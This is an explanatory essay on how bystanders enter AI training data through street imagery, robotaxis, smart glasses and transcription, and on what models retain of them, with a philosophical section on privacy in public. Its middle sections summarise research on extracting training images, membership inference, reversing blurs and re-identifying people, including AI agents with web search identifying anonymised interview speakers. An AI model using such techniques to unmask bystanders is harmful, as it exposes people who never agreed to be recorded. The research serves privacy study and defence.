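# Bystanders in AI Training Data and Their Claims over the Resulting Models

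## How bystanders end up in training data

Companies build many AI systems from recordings of streets, rooms and conversations, and those recordings include people who never agreed to take part. A bystander is someone whom a device or service records even though they do not use it and have no agreement with the company behind it. Lawyers and companies also call bystanders "non-users" or "third parties". Most of this recording is incidental capture, in which the operator wants something else, such as the layout of a junction or the words on a menu, and the person happens to be in the frame. It happens on a very large scale. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance cameras, reportedly holds more than 3 trillion street images (Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery*).

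### From the crossing to the model

Suppose a woman crosses the road in front of a car with cameras on its roof. The car might be surveying the street for a map, or it might be a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself. A robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries as many as 29 cameras, according to the company's website, as cited in NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. The car photographs her from several angles and stores the pictures with the time and its position.

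Back at the company, software may search the pictures for faces and licence plates and blur them, though some operators skip this step on purpose. Annotators then label the images so that a computer can use them, and in doing so they may look closely at the woman on the crossing. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments* describes annotators in Nairobi whose tasks include drawing boxes around objects.

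The labelled pictures are now training data, the examples an AI model learns from. A model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model a picture, compares the output with the label ("pedestrian, here") and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for millions of pictures. Many image generators don't need labels. Instead, the program adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the weights until the model can remove it. Either way, the woman's picture slightly changes a great many weights, and no single weight represents her.

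The finished model runs on its weights alone, so if the company later deletes the footage, the model does not change. This matters because most of the rights that companies offer bystanders concern the footage.

### Five routes

Street imagery is the oldest of the five routes. Google's researchers were already training a model on Street View pictures in 2017 to produce professional-looking photographs, according to Engadget's *Apple will use its street view Maps photos to train AI models* (2025). Apple's use of its Maps photos is the clearest current case. A second route is vehicles, such as Waymo's and Uber's, that record the road to train other vehicles to drive. Wearable cameras, above all Meta's smart glasses, extend this kind of recording indoors.

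When one participant in a call turns on a transcription service, everyone else on the call becomes a bystander whose voice it records. In August 2025, a man without an Otter.ai account sued the company, alleging that it had recorded him and trained on his words. The last route is photographs that other people upload. Meta trains its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and extended the practice to the EU in May 2025. Someone who posts a holiday picture has an account and some settings, but the people in the background may have neither.

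### Apple Look Around

Look Around, Apple's counterpart to Street View, shows streets from ground level in Apple Maps. Apple has sent out survey cars since 2015. Where cars cannot go, surveyors walk with a backpack that holds five to eight still cameras, taking one frame a second, and up to three lidar units, which measure distance with pulses of light.

For years Apple used its Look Around pictures for the map and for the software that blurs faces and license plates in it. 9to5Mac's *Apple Maps Look Around cars will now also take photos* (2025) reported that Apple had added a paragraph to its survey notice in March 2025. The paragraph said that blurred pictures from surveys beginning that month would also train models "related to image recognition, creation, and enhancement". 9to5Mac connected this with Image Playground, which draws pictures from typed prompts, and Clean Up, which removes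 unwanted objects from photos. Apple named no features in the notice and did not immediately respond when Engadget asked for more information.

Apple gave a fuller account to Estonia's data protection authority, which entered the paper in its public register in April 2026, six days before surveyors were due in Tallinn and Tartu. According to Apple's *Maps Data Collection Methodology* (2026), Apple uses raw pictures to train only its blurring software, and trains every other model on pictures that have already gone through blurring. For uses outside Maps, it also makes sure that images of any one place were taken at least six months apart, to protect privacy. Apple says its first objective is to remove anything in motion, since the product needs only stationary things. That should include the woman on the crossing, but it is not clear that she is removed, because the steps Apple goes on to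 describe are the blurring of faces and plates. The image models may well be trained on pictures that still show her coat and bag, with her face blurred.

Anyone can ask Apple to blur a face, a licence plate or their own house. Bystanders can also ask to access or delete images of themselves, but Apple limits this to unblurred imagery in its privacy notice and asks for the place and, preferably, the time to within 15 minutes. Apple's published schedule for survey cars in New York State in 2026 gives only the dates 1 January to 31 December. For backpack surveys, Apple publishes a map of the streets. Someone who saw the car and noted the time could provide these details, but someone who learned of the survey only from the schedule could not.

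The deletion request also covers only the raw copy, which Apple keeps for 12 months and uses to train only its blurring software. Apple trains its image models on the blurred copy, and does not say how long it keeps that copy or how a person can withdraw it. In Europe, Apple relies on legitimate interest, a ground in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for using personal data without consent, provided that the use is necessary and the person's own interests do not outweigh it. People can object to processing based on legitimate interest, so a European could write to Apple's privacy contact and object to training in particular, though Apple sets out no procedure for this.

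The scheme has also widened, at least on paper. Apple's 2026 notice for Germany refers to blurred imagery from its surveys in general, whereas the earlier wording covered only surveys from March 2025 on. When heise online's *Apple photographs city and countryside* reported on the scheme, the cars had last toured Germany in 2023 and 2024, so those pictures were excluded. The current wording includes them, though this does not prove that Apple uses them.

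All these arrangements date from a time when the concern was publication. *Apple startet Umfelderfassung in Deutschland* lists the conditions that German regulators set for camera cars, which were advance announcement, automatic blurring, and a right to object to the use of one's data and the display of one's house. Blurring works well for a person who does not want her neighbours to find her on a map, but much less well for someone who does not want to help build an image generator.

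### Fleets that record the road

Waymo's cars must detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them. In the European part of its privacy policy, Waymo (2026) says its vehicles may record the faces and licence plates of members of the public. It relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for using camera data for mapping, testing and improving its cars. Waymo does not make the data public. It sets no fixed retention period and promises only to keep personal information no longer than reasonably necessary.

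People in Europe without a Waymo account can ask for access or deletion, or object. British residents have a separate form for the exterior cameras, on which Waymo promises a blurred video of about 30 seconds to anyone who requests access and gives the precise place, date and time. Waymo's general rights page, *Exercising your privacy rights*, has forms for riders, former employees and job applicants, and an email address for anyone else.

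Draft terms that surfaced in 2025 treated riders better than pedestrians. Gizmodo's *Waymo Considering Using In-Vehicle Cameras to Sell Ads and Train Its AI* reported that Waymo was considering training AI on video from inside the car and would let riders opt out. An opt-out like this has to be tied to an account, and Waymo does not know who the pedestrians are. In an older help page, *Cameras inside the car*, Waymo assures readers that its systems are not designed to identify individual people from exterior footage. This protects pedestrians, but it also means that a pedestrian who wants her footage deleted has to find it herself.

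Uber goes further than either company by collecting road video through third-party drivers with cameras on ordinary cars and sharing it, with faces unblurred, with partners that build self-driving systems. Uber's reason, given in *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, is that drivers judge from eye contact or a quick turn of the head whether somebody is about to step off the kerb, and a model trained on blurred faces would lack those cues. Uber says that neither it nor its partners identify or profile anyone. Depending on where they live, people can ask for deletion, and under the GDPR they can object on grounds relating to their particular situation. Uber does not say whether a deletion request also covers footage its partners hold, or what happens to models they have already trained.

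### Glasses

Meta's camera glasses, which it sells with Ray-Ban and Oakley, take two kinds of pictures. Meta (2026) writes that photos and videos the wearer takes for their own gallery stay private unless the wearer shares them or uses them with Meta AI, the company's assistant. The glasses also take pictures so that the assistant can answer a question, for instance about a parking sign. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* reports that Meta does not train models on gallery pictures but can train them on assistant pictures. McArthur, in *Meta's AI-Powered Smart Glasses Raise Concerns About Privacy and User Data*, quotes a statement from Meta's website that "all photos processed with AI are stored and used to improve Meta products", including by training its AI with the help of reviewers.

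A white light on the frame blinks to warn people nearby when the wearer takes pictures for the gallery, which mostly end up on somebody's phone. Meta explains in *Bystander Privacy* (2025) that the light stays off when the camera serves AI features, because people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time. For those pictures, it promises other steps, such as removing key identifying information. The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses are built so that the light comes on for every use, but UploadVR's statement that it always comes on is wrong for later glasses. Bystanders therefore get no signal from the later glasses when the camera takes pictures that can end up in an AI model.

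The recording light on smart glasses does little to warn bystanders. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a survey by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a sign of recording.

Workers in Kenya who reviewed the pictures told two Swedish newspapers that the filter was imperfect. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) describes a recording of a partner who had never consented, made by glasses that a wearer had left on a bedside table. The newspapers' reports led to a lawsuit in California, which has covered bystanders as well as buyers since 31 August 2026. Meta disputes the allegations. It told Hong (2026), in *'Feeding the beast'*, that it may review what people share with Meta AI and takes steps to filter out identifying information.

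Meta is also testing glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, according to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Executives have discussed leaving the recording light off. Meta would not store the raw footage under that plan, which might still change.

### People as the subject, people as clutter

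Apple blurs bystanders and Uber does not because they are building different things. A system that detects pedestrians or predicts their movements needs pedestrians in its training data. A map does not need them, and they can hide the shopfronts it is meant to show. Most questions people ask smart glasses are about menus, plants and signs, so passers-by are usually irrelevant there too.

This matters to a bystander's case because a company that relies on legitimate interest has to show that it needs the data. When people are incidental to what the model is learning, the argument for keeping them recognisable is weak. Some companies already remove more than the face. Franchi and colleagues note that Nexar, a dashcam maker, blurs whole pedestrian figures, which makes crowded pictures somewhat less useful. When the model is learning about people, Uber's argument is persuasive, and pedestrians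 could benefit from cars that interpret their behaviour accurately. But that argument supports including pedestrians in general, and removing any one of them would do the model little harm.

Apple wants people out of its images, but it has to train its blurring software on unblurred pictures so that the software can learn what a face looks like.

### What a bystander might claim

The woman on the crossing might want any of five things. The most modest is to be told that a camera recorded her and that the recording may train a model. The other four largely depend on it. In Soares's report, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid calls finding this out the first hurdle. Even after clearing it, a person will find it very hard to prove from outside that a company trained on a given picture.

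She might object by telling the company to stop using her data or not to start. An objection is most useful before training begins. The strength of the right to object in Europe is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to the use of personal data for AI, but in October 2026 the member states backed a text without it, under which a company could sometimes continue using her data despite the objection.

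A request for removal can mean two different things. Deleting a bystander's pictures from the training data is ordinary file management once somebody has found them. Removing their effect from the model's weights requires machine unlearning, a set of techniques for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

A data dividend would pay a bystander a share of what the model earns and leave the model unchanged. That share would probably be tiny, because one picture changes the model's weights very little.

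The most drastic claim is for deletion of the model itself. A regulator or court can order a company to destroy a model it built on unlawfully obtained data, and everyone who uses the model then loses it.

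## What a trained model keeps of one person

When the picture of the woman on the crossing goes into training, it changes the model by one small correction each time the program comes to it. Image generators that learn by removing noise are called diffusion models. Their error, called the loss, is the squared difference between the noise that the program added to her picture and the model's estimate of that noise:

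L = ‖ε − f(x′, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise, x′ is the noisy picture, t is the amount of noise and f is the model. The program works out for each weight whether raising it would make the loss larger or smaller, and moves it slightly in the direction that helps:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of L for that weight)

The learning rate, η, is small. The program usually averages the slopes over a batch of pictures before it takes a step, so her picture accounts for only part of that step.

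Most of what the model can learn from her picture is also in millions of others, for example that coats have sleeves and that people on crossings tend to stand sideways to the traffic. Training on each of those pictures corrects the weights in similar ways, so the corrections add up. The fold of her scarf changes the weights in a way that no other picture repeats, and later corrections mostly undo that change. The model also has too few weights to store every image in full. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, has 890 million weights for 160 million training images, or between five and six weights per image, while one image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers.

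Models do keep some examples, though. Under the definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a model that labels things has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example, but would be unlikely to give it if trained on the same data without that example. The paper's theory is that some memorisation may be necessary for near-best accuracy, because rare cases have so few examples. If a data set contains only one picture of a unicyclist, a model can learn about unicyclists only from that person's picture.

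### Getting an image back out

Extraction means making a model reproduce one of its training examples. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) reports a well-known experiment of this kind. The researchers used Stable Diffusion because its training images were public, so they could check the results against them.

The researchers expected the model to have memorised duplicates, so they first searched the training set for images that appeared many times in nearly the same form. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in all. Each picture starts from different random noise, so the 500 should differ. When at least ten came out almost identical, the researchers flagged a likely copy and compared it with the training images.

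The researchers extracted 94 images that matched training images within a strict limit on pixel differences, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one image for every 3,200 captions, and these were the captions most likely to work. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Most had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, though the researchers had chosen to search among duplicated images.

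Imagen, a larger generator that Google had not released, leaked more. The same method recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. The researchers also tried the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training set and recovered three, each of which appeared there only once. They recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set. They attributed the difference to Imagen's size, longer training and smaller data set.

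This definition counts only near-copies. Stable Diffusion could also generate a new, recognisable image of Barack Obama, which Nasr and colleagues did not count because it did not match a particular photograph.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4 with far less computation than earlier attacks. Some were template verbatims, Webster's term for training images that are reproduced largely intact while parts of them vary. They appeared even in systems whose makers had removed duplicates from the training data. These attacks generally start from captions in the training data, but *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) raises the concern that somebody typing an ordinary request could get a training image by accident. Models that take no prompt are harder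 to attack because an attacker cannot steer them, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). However, *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that a video generator that worked without prompts reproduced clips from UCF-101, an academic collection of short videos of human actions.

None of this applies easily to the software in a robotaxi. A pedestrian detector returns bounding boxes and confidence scores, so an attacker gets no pictures from it, even after a million queries.

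### Detecting that an image was used

In membership inference, someone who already has a picture tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem for an attacker who can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so in the simplest method the attacker measures the loss on the picture and guesses "used" if it is below some threshold. A stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack, accounts for some pictures being easy for any model. The attacker trains stand-in models, some with the picture and some without, records the typical loss in each group, and checks which group the real model's loss resembles more.

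Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attack could identify the training images of diffusion models they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. The attack identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Extraction from similar models recovered copies of far fewer images, 1,280 or about 2.5% of the set, after the researchers had generated a million pictures.

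On large models the trace is much fainter. Researchers usually report AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training example above a random outside one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The new method in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reached 0.66 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, higher than all the older methods in the comparison. The attack in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) worked noticeably less well on Stable Diffusion than on a simpler diffusion model, which the researchers attributed partly to the size of the training set. Results for language models are similar. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled up the likelihood ratio attack, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical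 settings.

Recent results for speech are more worrying. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) covers text-to-speech models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific collection. The test for whether a given speaker was in the collection scored above 0.80, and close to 1.0 in the strongest settings. The test for a single recording scored between 0.80 and 0.90. A company that fine-tuned a voice model on its customers' calls would be in a similar position, and the speakers would include the people those customers talked to. These figures may not apply to transcription models, which produce text rather than voices.

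There is less evidence on driving models. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists membership inference among the threats to a car's vision system and describes how an attacker would proceed, but reports no measured attack on one. Carmakers have good reason to harden their models against deliberately misleading inputs, but the paper notes that models hardened this way leak more about their training data.

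Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that membership inference tests often flag images that merely resemble a training image. This matters for street pictures in particular, because two frames of the same junction taken a second apart are nearly identical, and a test could easily flag one that the company never used. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue more broadly that measuring how often a test gives false alarms would require a copy of the model that had not trained on the picture, which nobody outside the company can build. They accept extraction as sound proof, and also detection of data that its owner marked or planted beforehand, but a pedestrian cannot mark footage from someone else's camera.

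### Seen once, or seen every day

A passing car may take several nearly identical frames of the woman on the crossing, far fewer than the hundred near-copies typical of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion. A busy camera fleet could take hundreds of pictures of a man who sells newspapers at the same corner every morning. His clothes, the light and the camera angle would vary, but the stall and the shopfront behind it would stay the same. If a generator memorised anything from these pictures, it would probably be the corner, as a template with a figure of roughly his shape in it. This extrapolates from Webster's results and has not been measured. For uses outside Maps, Apple requires pictures of one place to be at least six months apart, which would help him a good deal.

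Removing duplicates from the training data only partly reduces how much of it can be recovered from a model. When Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of copies of training images they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986.

The evidence on rarity is mixed. In the same experiments, the pictures easiest to detect were the ones that looked least like the others, which fits the case of the unicyclist. But *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models copy common-looking examples first, even when every example is unique. The tests used artificial strings and then photographs of celebrities' faces, where the models reproduced pictures with common features earlier in training than pictures with rare ones. The two results may be compatible, since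 one concerns how soon a model reproduces a picture and the other how easily an outsider can tell that the model trained on it. The woman's ordinary coat makes her picture hard to detect, but it might not keep a small model from copying the picture if the model is trained for too long.

How long a model can train before it starts copying its training images depends on how many it has. A model that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained on 10,000 faces eventually produced copies 29% of the time, and one trained on 1,000 faces did so 98% of the time. The models learned to draw new faces before they began copying old ones, so a developer who stops training in time avoids most of the copying. Fleet operators have far more pictures than this, which protects both the woman and the newspaper seller.

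Captions that include names pose a separate risk because anyone can then ask a model for a particular person by name. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image generators on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages and on invented near-misses, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. A generator that has memorised someone draws much the same face each time, but a different face each time for an unfamiliar name. For the better-known half of the names, a test based on this difference separated real from invented names with an AUC of 0.95 on the generator where it worked best. For the least-known tenth, who still had Wikipedia pages, it did no better than chance.

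Street footage carries labels like "pedestrian", so neither the woman nor the newspaper seller is named in it. Someone in an uploaded holiday photo is more exposed if the caption names them, but captions seldom name people in the background. Anyone can run the test without a photograph by typing in their own name a few times and checking whether the same face keeps appearing, and whether it is theirs.

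### What blurring removes and leaves

Software has to find a face before it can blur it. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) compared several tools on street footage in which they had marked 349 faces by hand. Their own tool covered 97.1% of the faces, and deface, a free program, covered 96.6%. EgoBlur, which Meta developed for its Aria research glasses, covered 42.7% at its default setting and 59.9% at a more sensitive one. Meta did not design EgoBlur for car cameras and may use something else in its products. Still, a company that promises to blur faces may miss few or many of them, depending on the tool and its settings.

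Blurring may be reversible. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which spreads the information out but doesn't destroy all of it. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a program that searches for a picture which, when blurred in the same way, matches the blurred one. Plate-reading software recognised 35% of the characters on lightly blurred licence plates before this treatment and 88% after it. With a heavier blur, the figures were 26% and 60%. The method did not work on pixelated images, where whole blocks are replaced with their average colour. The researchers tested plates and digits because they thought it unethical to try to identify real people. They also assumed an attacker who knows exactly which software did the blurring, so these results are close to a worst case.

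With a strong blur, face recognition mostly fails. Buettner and colleagues used face-matching software to look for the original of each blurred face among the unblurred pictures. It was right for 4.0% of the faces in their own footage and 3.3% (37 of 1,136) in a public set of driving images. Of those 37 faces, 20 were ones the blurring tool had missed. Light blurring gave much less protection, with about half the faces matched correctly.

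A face is only one way to recognise somebody. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, list gait, clothing and body shape among the cues that survive anonymisation. In *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024), software that compared whole bodies outperformed software that compared faces, even on pictures chosen because the face was clearly visible. Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, had already found that a handful of tagged photos can be enough to recognise a person whose head is hidden. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) points out that acquaintances may recognise someone by pose and build even when automated matching fails.

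The car also stores the place and time of every picture. The woman's blurred figure means little to anyone who did not know she would be there. But everyone in the neighbourhood knows who stands at the newspaper seller's corner at eight in the morning, so they can identify him even with his face blurred.

Taking the names out of a meeting transcript may not make it anonymous. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested whether AI agents with web search could identify the speakers in synthetic interviews based on real people, after identifying details had been removed. None of the text edits tested fully prevented identification, and the agents improved sharply between April 2025 and July 2026. The test covered only people who had put matching facts about themselves online, so it does not measure the risk for everyone.

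These results all concern the stored recordings. A model trained on blurred pictures cannot reproduce a face missing from them, though it could in principle reproduce the coat, the stall and the corner.

### What blurring costs the developer

Companies that leave faces unblurred usually say the model needs them. Hukkelås and Lindseth checked this by training models on anonymised street pictures and testing them on ordinary ones. The table gives the models' scores, from 0 to 100, for finding and outlining people in two sets of street images.

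| Training pictures | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Faces replaced with generated ones | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Whole bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Whole bodies replaced with generated ones | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces barely reduced performance. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) reports that the loss was also too small to be statistically significant for two detectors trained on driving images. Blurring whole bodies ruined the models, because a model trained only on blurred people fails to detect unblurred ones. A company that needs a map can blur whole pedestrians, as Nexar does, but a company that trains pedestrian detectors can't.

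Uber's argument for unblurred faces concerns finer details, glances and turns of the head, and some evidence supports it. When Hukkelås and Lindseth trained a model to locate the joints and facial features of people in everyday photographs, blurring faces lowered its score from 65.2 to 53.5. Buettner and colleagues ran existing software of this kind on driving footage with blurred heads, and its results for the head mostly disagreed with its results on the originals (agreement scored 22 on a scale of 100).

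They then replaced the blurred heads with generated ones turned the same way, and agreement rose to 70. Face-matching software found the right original for only 6.2% of these faces. So a company can keep most of the information about where people are facing without keeping their faces. These tests did not measure whether generated faces also preserve eye contact, which may be the important question for Uber.

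### "My image is in the model"

A bystander who says that a model keeps her data is usually wrong if she means that someone could extract a copy from the weights. The woman on the crossing appears, unnamed, in a few frames among millions, and the model may only draw boxes. The newspaper seller has a somewhat better case, and the best case belongs to someone whose voice or face makes up a good part of a small fine-tuning collection. EU regulators similarly consider how likely it is that personal data can be extracted when they decide whether a model counts as anonymous. Nasr and colleagues note that even where extraction works, people in the technical and legal communities disagree about whether the model "contains" its training data.

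Anyone whose picture the company trained on can usually say truthfully that it helped make the model, even if the model holds no copy of it. Training on the picture changed the model's weights, but so slightly that attempts to estimate the value of one example tend to give results close to zero. If someone tries to extract the picture from the model and fails, that does not show that the company left it out. The best evidence that the company used the picture is its own list of training files. Outsiders can run a membership test, which tries to infer whether the picture was in the training data, but on a large model this gives only weak evidence.

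## Whether being recorded in public gives a moral claim

The woman on the crossing usually cannot show that a model holds a copy of her picture, because usually it doesn't. If the company owes her something, the reason must lie in how it got the picture or what it did with it. To say that she has a moral claim is to say that the company owes her something, whether or not a court would enforce it. The case against her is a short argument:

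1. Anyone may look at what is visible in a public place.
2. Anyone who may look at something may record it.
3. Anyone who may record something may learn from it.
4. Training a model on a street recording harms nobody in the recording.
5. So a company that trains on street recordings owes the people in them nothing.

In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, the philosopher Nissenbaum (1998) describes an older version of the view that being recorded in public gives no moral claim, which she calls the "knock-down" argument. Her example is a person who walks downtown in a red sweater. According to the argument, the wearer cannot expect strangers to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, because a rule forcing them to would restrict their freedom too much. The information is also so innocuous that almost anything outweighs the wearer's interest in it. Nissenbaum thinks the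 argument fails, but she found that philosophers had rarely challenged it directly.

### Looking and recording

Hardly anyone disputes that people may look at others in public. Even Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 for a general right not to be looked at, thought that people give it up in the street. According to course notes from Pomona College, she saw privacy as a collection of pieces of other rights, mainly rights over one's property and one's own person, rather than as a separate right. If you own a watch, others may not look at it without your permission, but by wearing it outdoors you permit anyone to look. Walking down the street gives others the same permission to look at you. A person at home has not given that permission, so someone who watches her there with an X-ray machine violates her rights.

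However, a waiver covers only what the person gives up. Thomson's pedestrian lets people look at her, but that doesn't settle whether she lets them keep pictures. The waiver is also a weak form of permission because, as Franchi and colleagues remark, opting out of street imagery increasingly means opting out of public space.

*The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* reaches a similar conclusion from an opposite starting point. It denies that anyone has a right to stop others from acquiring information, because acquiring information is not an action. For example, you see a red sweater because it is in front of you. But how people get information and what they do with it are actions, and others can have rights against those actions, which include fitting a car with 29 cameras and training a model.

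Letting people record whatever they could see in public once seemed safe because little came of it. Nissenbaum illustrates this with a detective novel in which a murder suspect was jogging in Central Park at the time of the crime. Hundreds of people saw him, but he has no alibi because none of them noticed him. Computers removed this protection, because a company can now keep everything it records indefinitely and combine it with other records. Some American judges reasoned as if nothing had changed. One court defended tax agents who had pieced together documents that a suspect had shredded into strips about four millimetres wide and thrown away. It compared the suspect to somebody who talks in public and risks being overheard.

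Nissenbaum answers that the argument relies on an ambiguity about what people have agreed to. Shoppers accept that other shoppers will see into their trolleys, but they have not agreed to let a firm record what is in every trolley and sell the list. People can let others see something without giving up control over it, and she points out that patents and copyright exist so that inventors and writers can do this.

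Still, people record each other in public all the time, and much of it is fine. *Walking with Robots* (2026) studies how travellers move around the cleaning robots at an airport, using footage of many hundreds of passers-by who were not asked for consent. The researchers' guidelines did not require consent in places with no usual expectation of privacy. They filmed in plain view, with written permission from the airport authority and consent from the cleaning staff who guided them. It would be odd to say that they wronged every traveller in the shot. But this shows only that some people may record some things for some purposes, while the argument needs anyone who can see something to be allowed to record it for any purpose.

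### Learning, and the question of harm

Perault (2026) wrote *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He argues that people who can lawfully access information can "read it, analyze it, and build on it". His argument is about the web, but it is easy to extend to public streets.

Much depends on whether training a model is the kind of learning that freedom of thought protects. The philosopher James McIntyre discusses this question for artists in *The Right to Restrict AI Training*, which Bozenhard (2026) summarises and criticises in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*. A student who studies a painting exercises freedom of thought, which typically outweighs any right the painter might have to stop the student. A model has no moral status, so it has no freedom of thought to weigh against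 the painter's claim. The same contrast applies to people recorded in public. It would be outrageous to order a passer-by to forget a woman they saw in the street, but an order to leave her picture out of a training set interferes with nobody's mind.

This removes an excuse for the company, but it does not give the woman a right. McIntyre doubts that artists' property rights are strong enough to support his argument, and the woman has not made anything. He prefers a second argument, based on art galleries, which may let visitors look at the pictures while banning cameras. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that whoever may look may also record, but it does not help her, because the right to ban cameras belongs to the gallery. Bozenhard objects that this leaves artists dependent on whoever owns the wall or the website. Pedestrians would depend on whoever runs the street, as the travellers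 at the airport depended on the authority that let the researchers in.

Bozenhard's own proposal is that people are answerable for what they learn from the work of others. We can blame a plagiarist or ask a novelist to explain a borrowing, but we cannot do this with an AI system. The proposal seems less useful for bystanders, because they can hold the company that chose the training data answerable.

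Using public information can wrong people even when they published it themselves. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson discuss Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, the British and Irish suicide-prevention charity. Radar monitored the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of emotional distress or suicidal thoughts. Rumbold and Wilson want an account of privacy on which such a use could violate somebody's rights, while their opponents hold that anyone who rightly has a piece of information may infer whatever they like from it. Whoever is right about Radar, training on street pictures is easier to defend. Radar drew conclusions about particular people and passed them to somebody who might know them, whereas a pedestrian detector learns what pedestrians look like and draws no conclusion about the woman whose picture helped train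 it. If she has a complaint about the training itself, it may not be about privacy.

The remaining premise is that nobody is harmed. One more street picture in a training set probably does the person in it no harm, but you can wrong someone without harming them. If a neighbour lets himself into your house while you are at work, reads for an hour and leaves everything as he found it, he owes you an apology even though you have lost nothing. So the company cannot defend itself by pointing to the lack of harm if it has wronged the person in the picture in some other way.

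### The setting the picture came from

Nissenbaum's alternative to the knock-down argument is a theory called contextual integrity. Every social setting has norms about what information people share and where it may go. Patients tell doctors their symptoms, for example, but would be alarmed if the doctors told their employers. Contextual integrity holds when people respect these norms, and breaking them violates someone's privacy. These norms apply in public places too. Nissenbaum borrows an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman of a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality private from her family and co-workers in Sacramento. Although she has marched in a public street, she would have good reason to feel violated if someone confronted her about it at the office.

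Later versions of the theory describe a flow of information by five features. They are the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition on which it moves, such as consent or a legal duty. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into an unacceptable one. Here are three flows that begin with the woman on the crossing:

| | A passer-by sees her | A car brakes for her | A company trains an image generator on her picture |
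|---|---|---|---|
| About | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman herself | The car's cameras | The fleet operator |
| Recipient | A stranger on the pavement | The car's driving software | The model's developers |
| Information | A glimpse of her | Her position and movement | Photographs with place and time |
| Condition | Each can see the other | The car has to avoid her | Nobody asks her |

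The last column largely follows the analysis of dashcam pictures by Franchi and colleagues, including Nissenbaum. They add that the people in such pictures generally cannot revoke the transfer unless they ask for blurring beforehand. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues more generally that AI developers detach data from its original setting and lose that setting's norms. Nissenbaum calls a break with established norms a *prima facie* violation, meaning one that counts against the practice unless somebody can justify it.

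A serious objection to contextual integrity is that norms change. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that once a practice has become normal, the theory cannot identify any violation in it, even if new technology makes it dangerous. Its example is the use of videos that people posted earlier to create deepfake pornography. Similarly, if camera cars become ordinary, the norms of the street may come to include them. Nissenbaum recognized this problem in 1998, citing a case in which police had spotted marijuana plants from a helicopter at 400 feet. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court reasoned that nobody can expect privacy from heights at which the public regularly flies. Nissenbaum replied that at least some norms protect something valuable whatever the current custom, such as people's power to decide who knows what about them.

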